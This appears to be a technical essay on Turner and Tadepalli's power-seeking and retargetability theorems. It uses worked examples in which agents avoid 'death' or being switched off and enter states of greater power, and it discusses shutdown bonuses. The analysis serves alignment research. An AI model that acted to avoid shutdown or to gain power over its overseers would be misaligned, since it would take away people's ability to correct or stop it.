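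The robot with the fixed list of moves also meets the definition vacuously. It always goes to the library, so no table makes it favour the dock. It therefore counts as retargetable from the dock to the other rooms, even though changing the table can't change its behaviour. The theorem's conclusion is true of this robot, but we learn nothing from it, because we had to know that the robot avoids the dock before we could check the conditions. If its programmer had written "left", the robot would favour the dock under every table and would not be retargetable away from it. The theorem therefore helps us predict the behaviour of an agent we have not yet observed when we can establish, from how the agent makes decisions, that changing the table would redirect it.

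### What happens when a condition fails

The theorem is false without the distinctness condition. Imagine a Pac-Man agent that dies when the values of death, apple and cherry, in that order, are (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) or (5, 0, 10), and eats the apple under the other three arrangements. Swapping death's value with the apple's turns each fatal arrangement into a safe one, and so does swapping it with the cherry's. If redirection and admissibility were enough, there would be at least twice as many safe arrangements as fatal ones. But there are three of each, because the two swaps produce the same three safe arrangements. Turner and Tadepalli tabulate an example with this structure to show why they need the distinctness condition.

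Admissibility matters when some utility functions are ruled out. Suppose the designer of the ordinary Pac-Man agent always gives the cherry 0. Only two utility functions remain, one with the 10 on death and one with the 10 on the apple. Swapping the values of death and the apple is still allowed, but swapping the values of death and the cherry is not, because it could give the cherry the 10. The rule is now only onefold retargetable, and the agent dies under half of the allowed utility functions instead of a third.

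### Retargetability has a direction

The ordinary Pac-Man agent is retargetable from death to fruit but not from fruit to death. That would require one permutation that turned all four fruit-choosing utility functions into death-choosing ones. The orbit contains only two death-choosing functions, and a permutation can't send four different functions to two.

The agent is not retargetable from fruit to death, even though we can always make it die, because the swap we need depends on the starting point. If the apple has the 10, we swap the apple with death, and if the cherry has the 10, we swap the cherry with death. If the definition let us pick a new permutation for each parameter, the agent would count as retargetable from fruit to death, and the theorem would give the wrong majority. The proof needs the same permutation throughout an orbit because otherwise two different parameters could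 become the same after permuting.

Some rules are retargetable in both directions. The peculiar agent above is an example, since either swap turns its fatal arrangements into safe ones and vice versa. If a rule is retargetable in both directions over the same set of allowed parameters, each side must have at least as many parameters as the other in every orbit, so the two numbers are equal.

"For most parameters" also fails to give a ranking of outcomes. The targeting parameter does not have to be a table of values, so suppose it is a dial with three settings. The setting determines how likely a robot is to go to each room:

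| Dial | Library | Kitchen | Dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

The library is more likely than the kitchen at two of the three settings, the kitchen is more likely than the dock at two, and the dock is more likely than the library at two. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle. So even if most parameters favour B over A and most favour C over B, it does not follow that most favour C over A.

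### From the larger set to power

The counting theorem applies to any two sets of outcomes, whether or not they relate to power. Let A contain only the library, and let B contain the kitchen and the dock. By the same argument as before, the robot that reads the table ends up in B under four of the six tables, so it stays out of the library under most tables. This is not power-seeking, since one of the two outcomes in B is being switched off.

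To get from "the agent usually chooses B" to "the agent usually seeks power", we need to know that the environment requires the agent to pass through states that give it more power before it can reach the outcomes in B. In Pac-Man, the agent must stay alive to reach either fruit. Turner and Tadepalli appeal here to the intuition that a living agent has more options than a dead one.

Turner and colleagues had already given a formal definition of power. They started from the view that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A person in chains has little power in this sense, because most goals are harder to achieve in chains. To measure this ability in an MDP, they average the value of a state over many reward functions:

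POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s, R) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, R) is the highest expected return the agent could get from state s if its reward function were R. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can't control it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the total bounded as γ approaches 1.

For the delivery robots, suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and that a robot in a terminal state keeps collecting that state's reward at every later step. At the dock the robot can only stay put, so its POWER there is the dock's average reward, 1/2. In the corridor it can choose the better of the library and the kitchen, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two rewards, 2/3. An action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER.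 Turning right on the landing therefore seeks more power than turning left.

These figures depend on which reward functions we average over. If we used only functions that give a reward of 1 at the dock and 0 everywhere else, the dock would have a POWER of 1 and the corridor a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues handled this by counting permutations again. For any distribution of reward functions, as long as the rewards are bounded, at least as many of its permutations give the corridor more POWER than the dock as give it less.

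The definition also assumes the agent could find the best policy for every reward function. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so under this definition a ticket buyer would have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore suggested a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. Suppose one door leads to two open rooms, and another leads to one open room and two rooms locked with codes that nobody could guess. With the same random rewards, the side with the locked rooms has a POWER of 3/4 and the side with two open rooms has 2/3. For an agent that can't open the locks, the POWER of the side with the locked rooms falls to 1/2, so the agent would gain more power by choosing the two open rooms.

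### When the powerful choice is a detour

Turner and colleagues proved that an action leading to more power isn't always optimal for most reward functions. We can reproduce the figures in their example with a building that has a reading room, a workshop and a storeroom. From the landing, the robot can enter either the reading room or the workshop. It can go on from the reading room to the workshop and from the workshop to the storeroom, but it can't go back. It can stay in any room for any number of steps, and it collects that room's reward at each step.

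Rewards are random as before, and the discount rate is very close to 1. From the reading room the robot can reach all three rooms, so its POWER is 3/4, the average of the largest of three random numbers. From the workshop it can reach only two, so its POWER is 2/3. The robot therefore seeks more power by entering the reading room. But entering the reading room is optimal only if that room has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. In the other two thirds, the robot should go straight to the workshop, because the reading room would only delay it.

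POWER averages how much the robot could get, whereas "optimal for most reward functions" is a count of how often an action is best. The two agree at a fork, where each action leads to final destinations that the other cuts off, and one action's destinations include a copy of the other's. The landing in the original building is a fork, and Turner and colleagues think forks are fairly common in environments where some actions are irreversible. In the new building the robot can reach the workshop and the storeroom whichever way it goes first, so there is no fork.

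### The two roles of reward functions

Reward functions appear in this argument in two places. They can be the parameter we permute, as when the designer rearranges her table and we count the arrangements under which the robot turns right. They also appear in the average that defines POWER, where they are hypothetical. We use them to calculate what the corridor would be worth to many agents with different goals, and the robot in the corridor never receives most of them.

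The permuted parameter is easy to confuse with the reward functions we average over to measure power, especially when the parameter is a utility function, as it is in Pac-Man. Elstner, replying online to a reader's summary of his article on the theorems, objected that the summary missed the most important part, power-seeking itself, and added that the average is over reward functions, not utility functions. He is right about the average, but this doesn't restrict the parameter. We can permute an agent's utility function to find out which outcomes the agent usually brings about, then average over reward functions to find out whether it gained power on the way.

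Turner and Tadepalli likewise treat retargetability as a property of the process that produces a policy, and power-seeking as a property of the policy. An agent can seek power without a reward function of its own. The robot with the fixed list turns right every morning and enters the corridor, where POWER is 2/3, compared with 1/2 at the dock. It seeks power by the formal definition, and would do so whatever the designer wrote in her table.

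## Which decision rules are retargetable, and which are not

The robot with the fixed list of moves goes to the library whatever the designer writes in her table, but its programmer can redirect it by editing the list. Of the four possible lists of two moves, the two that begin with "left" take the robot to the dock. Swapping "left" and "right" in these two lists makes one end in the library and the other in the kitchen. So if the targeting parameter θ is the list, the robot is retargetable from the dock to the other rooms. It is also retargetable in the opposite direction. Two lists lead to the dock and two lead elsewhere, so neither side has a majority.

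We therefore can't say whether an agent is retargetable until we decide which part of it is θ and which part is the decision rule. The decision rule is the fixed procedure that turns θ into probabilities of outcomes. The robot that reads the table follows the rule "go to the place with the highest number", and its θ is the table. If the designer copied today's numbers into the program and removed the input, the robot would still go to the library, but changing the table would no longer redirect it.

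θ need not assign a value to anything. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the Pac-Man agent dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Exchanging 1 with any of the other five numbers saves the agent, so the rule is fivefold retargetable from death to fruit.

### Two names for the parameter

Most discussions of the theorems call θ either a utility function or a reward function, and the choice of word has caused confusion. Elstner argued about it with CarolusRenniusVitellius (CharlesRW), the reader whose summary he had rejected, in the comments on markov's *Stampy's AI Safety Info* (2023), a list of new explanatory articles that included Elstner's. CharlesRW had written about training agents on different utility functions. After Elstner's first reply, CharlesRW said that "utility function", "reward function" and "θ" all seemed to name whatever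 changes when someone retargets the agent. Elstner disagreed, saying that utility functions concern how an agent makes decisions, for example by maximising utility, while reward functions are θ, the input to that decision-making. In his view, we can retarget the agent only if it has what he called a "retargetable utility function".

CharlesRW suspected that Elstner also meant something different by "agent". For CharlesRW, an agent was the decision rule together with one fixed θ. Changing θ gives a different agent, because in reinforcement learning this would probably require training a new one. Perhaps Elstner thought of θ as an input that could change while the agent stayed the same. Elstner answered that θ belongs to the training procedure, not the agent. CharlesRW concluded that they agreed on these points "modulo terminology".

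Turner and Tadepalli's usage does not fit Elstner's scheme. In their main Pac-Man example, θ is the agent's utility function, but in their discussion of *Montezuma's Revenge* it is a reward function. They also mix the two within the Pac-Man discussion, where they describe an agent that chooses at random as ignoring "the reward function", although they have just introduced the parameter as a utility function. In a footnote, they admit to using "reward function" somewhat loosely, as if it described a trained agent's goals, and they cite Turner's essay arguing against that assumption.

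CharlesRW was therefore right that both words refer to θ in this literature. Elstner had noticed a real distinction but attached it to the wrong words. His "retargetable utility function" is a decision rule, the procedure that uses a utility function. Someone can redirect that procedure, whereas the utility function itself is only a list of numbers and has nothing in it to redirect.

Treating "utility function" and "reward function" as interchangeable also causes confusion when a single system involves both. A designer may use a reward function in a training process that produces an agent with a learned goal. θ is the reward function if we ask how the training process responds to new rewards, but it is the utility function describing the learned goal if we ask how the trained agent would behave with a different goal. These questions concern two decision rules, and one may be retargetable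 while the other is not.

Even calling θ "the agent's utility function" can mislead. Imagine an agent that always brings about the outcome with the lowest θ. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense, the utility function that represents its choices is −θ, because that is the function it maximises. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers this agent with θ as the parameter, since all we need to know is which input varies and how the agent responds to it. (CharlesRW's other objection, that the theorems describe ensembles of agents and not any particular one, does not depend on what we call θ.)

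### Six rules that use the values

Turner and Tadepalli prove that a family of decision rules is retargetable. We can compare six of these rules by applying each one to all six ways of assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the apple and the cherry in the Pac-Man example. The rules treat the apple and the cherry alike, so the probability of death depends only on death's value. Death has each value in two of the six assignments.

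| Decision rule | P(death) if death has 10 | If death has 5 | If death has 0 | Arrangements favouring death | Ties | Arrangements favouring fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Minimiser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Boltzmann chooser, temperature 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Best of 2 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
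| Quantilizer, top half, uniform base | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The maximiser picks the outcome with the highest value and the minimiser the one with the lowest. A Boltzmann chooser can pick any outcome, but is exponentially more likely to pick one with a higher value:

P(outcome) = exp(value / T) / sum of exp(value / T) over all outcomes

The temperature T controls how strongly the values influence the choice. At a temperature of 1, the agent almost always picks the option with value 10. As T rises, the three probabilities move towards one third each. When death has the value 10, the two fruits together become as likely as death at the temperature where exp(10/T) = exp(5/T) + 1. Writing x for exp(5/T) gives x² = x + 1, so x is about 1.618 and T is about 10.4. At any higher temperature, fruit is more likely than death under all six arrangements of the values.

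A satisficer picks at random from the outcomes whose value reaches some threshold. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 both qualify. If death has either of these values, the agent is equally likely to choose death or the fruit that has the other one. It is more likely to choose fruit only when death has the 0, so two of the six arrangements favour fruit and the other four are ties. Turner and Tadepalli state in their caption that all four rules in their table strictly favour fruit in two thirds of the arrangements. This is true of the maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann chooser, but by their own figures the satisficer does so in only one third.

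The mistake does not affect the theorem, because two is still at least twice zero. But it shows how little the theorem can guarantee. This satisficer has a 50% chance of dying under four of the six utility functions, yet it still satisfies "for most utility functions, fruit over death". The result also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 6, only the outcome with utility 10 is good enough, so the satisficer behaves like the maximiser. With a threshold of 0, every outcome is good enough, so it picks each one a third of the time.

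The best-of-k rule draws k outcomes at random with replacement and takes the best of them. With two draws, the chance of missing the 10 both times is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the agent gets it with probability 5/9. The agent is therefore still more likely to die than not when death has the 10. With one draw the rule is a uniformly random choice, and with many draws it is close to maximising.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over the options, ranks the options by expected utility, and samples from the top fraction of the distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers. Under a uniform base distribution, each Pac-Man outcome has a base probability of 1/3. The top half of the distribution then contains the best outcome's full 1/3 and 1/6 from the second best, so an agent sampling from it chooses the best outcome with probability 2/3 and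 the second best with probability 1/3.

When death has the highest value, its probability falls from 1 under the maximiser to 2/3 under the quantilizer and 5/9 under the best-of-2 rule. The count remains two against four because it depends only on which side is more likely, not on how much more likely it is. So an agent that optimises less hard may be considerably safer or more dangerous than a maximiser, even though the theorem's conclusion is the same for both.

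### Why expected utilities are enough

All six rules distinguish between options only by their expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli call such rules "EU-determined". The probability that an EU-determined rule selects something from a set X depends only on the list of expected utilities for X and the list for the whole menu, with one entry per option, so it doesn't matter which option is death and which is the apple.

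Their theorem applies when B contains n copies of A, and each permutation that produces a copy swaps outcomes in pairs, leaves the other copies in place, and leaves the menu as a whole unchanged. Then, for every EU-determined rule, every orbit of utility functions contains at least n times as many functions that favour B as functions that favour A.

We can prove this for Pac-Man, where n = 2, in four steps.

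1. Exchange the names "death" and "apple" everywhere, both on the menu and in the utility function. Every option keeps its expected utility, so an EU-determined rule gives the renamed options the same probabilities as before. If φ is the swap and u the utility function, then p(φ·X | φ·u) = p(X | u).
2. Suppose the agent dies with probability 0.7 under u. After the swap it chooses the apple with probability 0.7, and it dies with whatever probability the apple had before, which was at most 0.3. The swap has therefore redirected the agent from death to fruit. The same reasoning works for any u that makes death more likely than fruit, and for the swap of death and the cherry.
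3. All utility functions are allowed, so the new ones are too.
4. The two swaps never produce the same utility function. If u favours death, then after the first swap the apple is more likely than the cherry. After the second, the cherry is more likely than the apple. No single utility function can do both.

These steps establish the three conditions of the counting theorem, which then gives the majority.

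The proof doesn't require the agent to prefer high values to low ones. For example, it covers an agent that chooses the outcome whose value is closest to 5. That agent dies when death has value 5, which is again in two of the six arrangements. The proof also covers mixtures, such as an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to maximise or minimise, because this agent uses only expected utilities. It has an even chance of dying when death has value 10 or 0, and it never dies when death has value 5. Death and fruit are therefore equally likely in four arrangements, and fruit is more likely in two, as with the satisficer.

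For every rule in the table except the quantilizer, Turner and Tadepalli also prove a version of the result in which θ is a probability distribution over utility functions. We permute a distribution by applying the same permutation to every utility function it might produce. This version is useful when a designer knows only roughly how an agent's utilities will turn out.

The proof requires a decision rule to respond to the values of outcomes and not to their names, but it doesn't require the rule to be EU-determined. For example, a very cautious agent might choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. This rule is not EU-determined, because two options with the same expected utility can have different worst outcomes. But renaming the outcomes consistently leaves the choice unchanged, so steps 1 to 4 still hold.

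Whether a decision rule is retargetable depends on the environment as much as on the rule. A maximiser is EU-determined, but the theorem does not cover the maximiser that faced the two unreliable lifts, because neither lift was a copy of the dock option. We therefore have to specify both the options and θ before calling maximising "retargetable".

### Rules that ignore the parameter

The robot with the fixed list met the definition of retargetability without using the table, because it never favoured the dock. Turner and Tadepalli's random chooser, which picks each of the three Pac-Man outcomes with probability 1/3, counts as retargetable from death to fruit for the same reason. They call this kind of case trivial. Their "stubborn" rule chooses death under every utility function, so it isn't retargetable from death to fruit.

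A rule that ignores θ is retargetable from A to B exactly when it doesn't favour A over B. If it does favour A, it does so for every θ, so permuting θ can't change that.

One could rule out the trivial cases by also requiring that at least one parameter in the orbit favour A. The random chooser would then fail, and so would the robot with the fixed list when θ is the table. The satisficer with a threshold of 3 would fail for the arrangements of 10, 5 and 0, but pass for the arrangements of 10, 0 and 0, where it dies whenever death is assigned the 10 because no other option meets the threshold. The counting theorem holds without this requirement, but anyone who uses the theorem to predict an unfamiliar agent's behaviour should check that the agent meets the requirement.

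The random chooser picks a final outcome at random and then does whatever is necessary to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random. Suppose both fruits lie beyond three junctions, and one wrong turn at any of them is fatal. An agent that picks a fruit or death at random, and knows the way, survives two thirds of the time, while an agent that tosses a coin at each junction survives one time in eight. The second agent is more likely to die than to reach a fruit under every utility function, so it is not retargetable from death to fruit. Picking outcomes at random favours the larger set because the agent can reach whichever outcome it picks.

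A more practical case is a program that learns to play the simplified Pac-Man game by copying recordings of a human player. The player reached the apple in 60% of games and the cherry in 35%, and ran into the ghost in the other 5%. If the program copies the player perfectly, it also dies in 5% of games, and writing a new utility function for it doesn't change that. Like the random chooser, it counts as retargetable from death to fruit because it already favours fruit. If the player had usually run into the ghost, the program would too, and it would fail the definition as the stubborn rule does. In both cases, we learn whether the program is likely to survive by watching the player, and counting utility functions adds no further evidence.

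The imitator does, however, take the recordings as input. Let θ be the three frequencies, 5%, 60% and 35%, and suppose we can rearrange them among the outcomes by replacing some recordings. The imitator favours death only when death has the 60%, which happens in two of the six arrangements. In those two, swapping death's frequency with either fruit's makes the imitator favour that fruit instead, so it is twofold retargetable from death to fruit through its recordings. Imitation learning is therefore retargetable through its training data, though not through a utility function.

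### Rules with a built-in bias

Some agents fall between the maximiser and the stubborn rule because they use θ but also favour some outcomes regardless of it. A quantilizer with a non-uniform base distribution is one example. Its base distribution might give death a probability of 0.6 and each fruit 0.2, with the agent again sampling from the top half.

If death has the 10, it fills the top half and the agent certainly dies. If death has the 5, the best fruit fills 0.2 of the available 0.5 and death fills the other 0.3, so the agent dies with probability 0.6. If death has the 0, the two fruits fill 0.4 and death fills the last 0.1, so the agent dies with probability 0.2. The agent is more likely to die than to get fruit in four of the six arrangements, and it is not retargetable from death to fruit.

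The rule fails because its choice probabilities depend on which option is which, as well as on the options' utilities. If we swap death and the apple in the utility function, the base distribution still gives death 0.6, so step 1 of the proof no longer works. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for quantilizers only when the base distribution is uniform. They conjecture that it also holds for a non-uniform one if every option in B has at least as much base probability as every option in A. The distribution above violates this condition because death has three times the base probability of either fruit.

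A simpler kind of bias is a fixed bonus, as in this invented example, which is not from Turner and Tadepalli's paper. An agent's utility for each fruit is the fruit's value in θ. Its utility for death is death's value in θ plus a bonus b, which stays with death when we permute θ. The agent maximises utility and tosses a fair coin if death and a fruit tie.

| Bonus b | If death has 10 (best fruit 5) | If death has 5 (best fruit 10) | If death has 0 (best fruit 10) | Arrangements in which death wins |
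|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 against 5: dies | 9 against 10: survives | 4 against 10: survives | 2 of 6 |
| 5 | 15 against 5: dies | 10 against 10: tie | 5 against 10: survives | 2 of 6, with 2 ties |
| 6 | 16 against 5: dies | 11 against 10: dies | 6 against 10: survives | 4 of 6 |
| 11 | 21 against 5: dies | 16 against 10: dies | 11 against 10: dies | 6 of 6 |

At b = 4 the bonus doesn't change the outcome, so the agent is still twofold retargetable from death to fruit within this orbit, by the same two swaps. At b = 6 four arrangements favour death and only two favour fruit, so the agent is instead twofold retargetable from fruit to death. At b = 11 the agent dies in every arrangement, so within this orbit it behaves identically to the stubborn rule.

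The change happens at b = 5, where the agent survives for certain only if death has the 0. With values listed in the order death, apple, cherry, the two arrangements that favour death are (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). To give death the 0, a permutation must move the cherry's value to death in the first arrangement and the apple's value to death in the second. No single permutation does both, so the rule is already not retargetable from death to fruit. But two arrangements favour fruit and two favour death, so the inequality in the counting theorem (here with n = 1) still holds. This shows that retargetability, though sufficient for the inequality, is not necessary for it.

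The size of the bonus matters only relative to the differences between the values in θ. If the designer multiplies the values by ten, to 100, 50 and 0, death wins in only two arrangements even with a bonus of 11. If she divides them by ten, to 1, 0.5 and 0, a bonus of 4 makes death win in all six. Rescaling a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function should not change an agent's choices, but rescaling θ changes them here because θ is only part of this agent's utility function and the bonus is not rescaled with it.

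The definition of retargetability covers every allowed parameter, so the figures above hold only if the allowed parameters are the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0. If all utility functions are allowed, any positive bonus for death makes the rule non-retargetable, because some utility functions have values that differ by less than the bonus, and the agent dies under every arrangement of those values. A fixed penalty for death never has this effect. If the agent chooses death despite the penalty, death must have the highest value, and swapping that value with either fruit's makes the agent choose that fruit instead. With a penalty of more than 5, the agent never dies under any arrangement of 10, 5 and 0, and the theorem is trivially true of that orbit, as it is of the random chooser.

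A designer who wants an agent to accept being switched off might consider giving it a bonus for being switched off. In the example, this would make the agent less useful. With a bonus of b = 6, the agent fetches a fruit only when θ ranks being switched off last, and with b = 11 it never fetches one. A smaller bonus would keep the agent useful but leave the count unchanged.

The result changes again if we permute the agent's total utilities, so that the bonus moves with them. If b = 6 and θ gives death 10, the apple 5 and the cherry 0, the total utilities are 16, 5 and 0. Death gets the 16 in two of the six arrangements of these totals, so the agent dies in two and survives in four. With total utility as the parameter, the agent is an ordinary maximiser and is twofold retargetable from death to fruit. But a designer who can edit only θ cannot move the bonus, and the agent dies in four of the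 six arrangements of θ.

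## What the parameter assigns values to: actions, states, histories or features

Whether the agent with a bonus for death was retargetable from death to fruit depended on which of its numbers we permuted, but those numbers always belonged to the same three outcomes: death, the apple and the cherry. θ could instead assign values to every action, every state, every complete history or a few features, such as the colour of a room. This choice determines which permutations are possible, so the same agent in the same environment can avoid being switched off under most permutations of one θ but only half the permutations of another.

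### One environment, three counts

In an invented example, an agent first chooses "off" or "on", and then sends two commands, each of them "x" or "y". If it is on, each command takes it to the room of that name, and its screen shows the room. If it is off, it can still send the commands, but it goes nowhere and its screen stays blank. The agent knows all this and brings about whichever outcome has the highest value. All the values in θ are different.

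Suppose θ assigns a value to each sequence of actions. Two commands can be sent in four ways after either "off" or "on", so four sequences begin with "off" and four with "on". An "off" sequence therefore has the highest value in half of the possible arrangements of values among the sequences.

If θ instead assigns a value to each sequence of screens, "off" leads to only one outcome, two blank screens in a row. "On" still leads to four, so "off" is best in a fifth of the arrangements. If θ assigns values only to final states, the outcomes are the blank screen, room x and room y, and "off" is best in a third of the arrangements.

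| What θ assigns values to | Outcomes after "off" | Outcomes after "on" | Possible arrangements | Arrangements in which "off" is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of actions | 4 | 4 | 40,320 | 20,160 (one half) |
| Sequences of screens | 1 | 4 | 120 | 24 (one fifth) |
| Final states | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 (one third) |

With sequences of actions, we can swap each "off" sequence with the "on" sequence that has the same two commands. This swap turns every θ that favours "off" into one that favours "on", and vice versa. The agent is retargetable in both directions, so neither side can have a majority. With sequences of screens, the swap is impossible because there is only one "off" outcome to exchange with four others.

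The gap widens if the agent sends more commands. With ten commands, "off" is still best in half of the arrangements when θ assigns values to actions, and in a third when it assigns them to final states. When θ assigns values to sequences of screens, "on" leads to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes, so "off" is best in only one of every 1,025 arrangements.

An action can also leave the agent with partial control. Suppose the agent can choose "sleep", which makes it ignore the first command and obey the second. "Sleep" leads to two sequences of screens and "on" leads to four, so if these are the only two options, "sleep" is best in a third of the arrangements. But if θ assigns values only to final states, the two actions are equally good under every arrangement, because the agent can reach both rooms after either one.

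### Turner's pixel example

Turner published a much larger example of this kind in 2021. An agent looks at a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on the image. If it flips the second pixel instead, it keeps control for another 49 steps and can produce 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ different sequences of images. When θ assigns values to these sequences, dying is better than flipping the second pixel in at most one of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 arrangements of those values.

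When θ values histories that also record the agent's actions, this enormous majority disappears. Every first move then leads to the same number of histories, as "off" and "on" did. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for a utility function drawn at random from this set would look like random twitching. He worked this out only for deterministic environments. He expected much the same in stochastic ones but did not prove it.

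He also considered a reward function over states, using an image of 2 by 2 pixels. An agent that stays alive can produce 4⁴⁹ sequences of images, or about 3 × 10²⁹. But if the agent maximises its average reward per step and stays in the final state forever, only the final image matters. Turner counted 16 possible final images for the living agent and one for the dead agent, which would mean that at least 16/17 of the arrangements favour staying alive. The figure should be 8/9, because each move flips exactly one pixel and so changes whether the number of black pixels is odd or even. Only 8 of the 16 images can therefore appear at the last step. The correction strengthens Turner's point that state-based rewards produce a much smaller majority than utilities over sequences of images.

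Turner concluded that agents seek power because they care about what they will observe or what the world will be like, not about which actions they take. This is plausible, but an agent that cares only about its actions isn't necessarily safe. Half of the arrangements in the off/on example still favour "on", and a utility function over actions can reward any sequence of actions, including a harmful one. In 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay's technical claims were correct but had no practical relevance to alignment, because he had treated reward functions as if they were goals.

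Chess programs provide some experimental evidence that valuing moves differs from valuing what comes later. These programs usually look several moves ahead and score the positions they find. Beal and Smith replaced the scores with random numbers. With random scores, a program that looks only one move ahead plays at random, but programs that looked further ahead beat those that looked less far. A move with many continuations gives the program more chances of finding a high number, so deeper search favours moves that keep the program's pieces mobile. Mobility is useful in ordinary chess, which is why these programs won.

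### Rewards for states and utilities for histories

A reward function over states also ranks complete histories, because we can add up the rewards along each one. Suppose, in the off/on example, that there is no discounting and the reward is 3 in room x, 2 at a blank screen and 1 in room y. Two steps in x return 6, one step in each room or two at a blank screen return 4, and two steps in y return 2. The agent should choose "on" and spend both steps in x.

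"Off" is best in a third of the arrangements, not a fifth, even though there are five sequences of screens, because we can permute only the three rewards. The agent can spend both steps in whichever room has the higher reward, so "off" is best only when the blank screen has the highest reward of the three. This is true at any discount rate.

The two counts differ because many utility functions over histories do not correspond to any reward function over these states. One example is a preference for visiting both rooms, which is similar to the owner's wish that her delivery robot alternate between the library and the kitchen. Such goals add to the ways staying on can be best, but a state-based reward function can't express them.

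We can also change a count by describing the environment differently. Suppose the screen prints a log of every command the agent sends, even when the agent is off. "Off" now leads to four sequences of screens, one for each pair of commands, and is best in half of the arrangements. The same happens to the final states if we include the log in the state. We can add such a log to any MDP.

The log also changes the agent's power. With the same random rewards as for the delivery robots, and a discount rate very close to 1, POWER without the log is 1/2 after "off" and 2/3 after "on", as at the dock and in the corridor. With the log, the agent can choose the best of four final states either way, so POWER is 4/5 in both cases. By this measure, an agent with the log gives up no power by switching itself off, even though the log doesn't affect what it can do in the rooms. *Will artificial agents pursue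 power by default?* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals.

Leaving the log out seems reasonable, because hardly anyone would want an agent to care which commands it sent while it was switched off. But this is an assumption about the agent's likely goals, and we have to make it before we can start counting.

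### The first action and the final screen in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game in which one agent stayed at the top of a ladder indefinitely. The player explores a temple full of deadly traps. The standard score rewards picking up items (keys, swords, torches and amulets), opening doors and, eventually, completing the level. These rewards are rare, so the game is notoriously hard for learning algorithms. The player starts on a platform in the first room and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. At the start, "down" descends a ladder and "up" does nothing.

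Suppose θ assigns a reward to every action in every state, and the agent starts with whichever of five available actions has the highest immediate reward. "Down" is best in a fifth of the ways to arrange the rewards among these actions. When it is best, swapping its reward with that of any of the other four makes that action best instead, so the rule is fourfold retargetable from "down" to the rest.

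Turner and Tadepalli then imagine that the agent will die unless its first action is "down". An agent that looks only at the reward for its first action still avoids "down" under four fifths of the arrangements, so it usually dies. But if θ assigns rewards to states and the agent plans ahead, staying alive is optimal under most arrangements, and so is going down. As an invented example, suppose nine final screens are possible after "down" and the other four actions all lead to the same death screen. "Down" is then best in nine tenths of the arrangements of values for the ten screens.

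A claim that an agent is retargetable should specify whether it concerns the agent's immediate actions or the results it brings about later. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less concerning, but also less useful in practice. A person who wants a robot to clean a room cares about the state of the room and would rather not specify every movement.

They next ask how often an agent would leave the first room. θ now gives a reward to every possible screen, and the agent maximises the reward of the screen it sees at step 1,000. They divide the screens the agent could reach by then into a "leave" group, which can appear only if the agent has left the first room, and a "stay" group, which contains the rest. A view of the first room can belong to the "leave" group, for example if the inventory shows a sword the agent could only have found elsewhere.

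The agent is n-fold retargetable from staying to leaving, where

n = ⌊number of "leave" screens / number of "stay" screens⌋

and the brackets mean that we round down. To prove this, we pair every "stay" screen with a different "leave" screen and swap their rewards. We then do the same with a new group of "leave" screens, and continue until there are too few left for another full group. Each group gives one of the n permutations that the counting theorem requires.

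Turner and Tadepalli argue that n is large because an agent that leaves can reach more rooms, more combinations of items and more scores, but they do not give a number for it. For example, if there were 1,000 "stay" screens and 250,500 "leave" screens, n would be 250, and leaving would be at least as good as staying in at least 250/251 of the arrangements.

The ratio also depends on what the screen displays. If we cropped out the score, screens that differed only in the score would become a single outcome, and n could change without any change to the game. Leaving the first room would presumably still have a large majority, because the other rooms would still look different. The calculation also assumes that the agent can find the best screen, but a learned policy may never leave the first room.

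### Objectives built from features

Nobody writes a separate reward for every screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*. A designer would be more likely to choose a few features, such as the number of keys and swords in the inventory, and give each one a weight. The reward in a state s is then

R(s) = α₁ × f₁(s) + α₂ × f₂(s) + …

where each f measures a feature and each α is its weight. The weights become the targeting parameter, so we can permute four or five numbers instead of thousands.

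Turner has illustrated the effect with gridworlds, which are small maps of squares that an agent can move between. In one of them, the agent can finish on either of two squares on the left or any of three on the right. If every square has its own value, going right is best in three fifths of the arrangements of those values. The theorem guarantees only half, because three squares do not contain two separate copies of two squares. Suppose instead that the reward depends only on the shape drawn on a square. The only shape on the left is a triangle, and the right has a circle and a star. If the three shapes have different positive weights, going right is best in two thirds of the arrangements of those weights.

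The choice of features can also reduce a majority. In the off/on example, if the designer distinguishes only between a blank screen and a lit one, the two weights can be arranged in two ways, and "off" is best in one of them. Turner points out that a feature recording only whether an agent is alive or dead would have the same effect, even if the ratio for unrestricted reward functions were 1,000 to 1.

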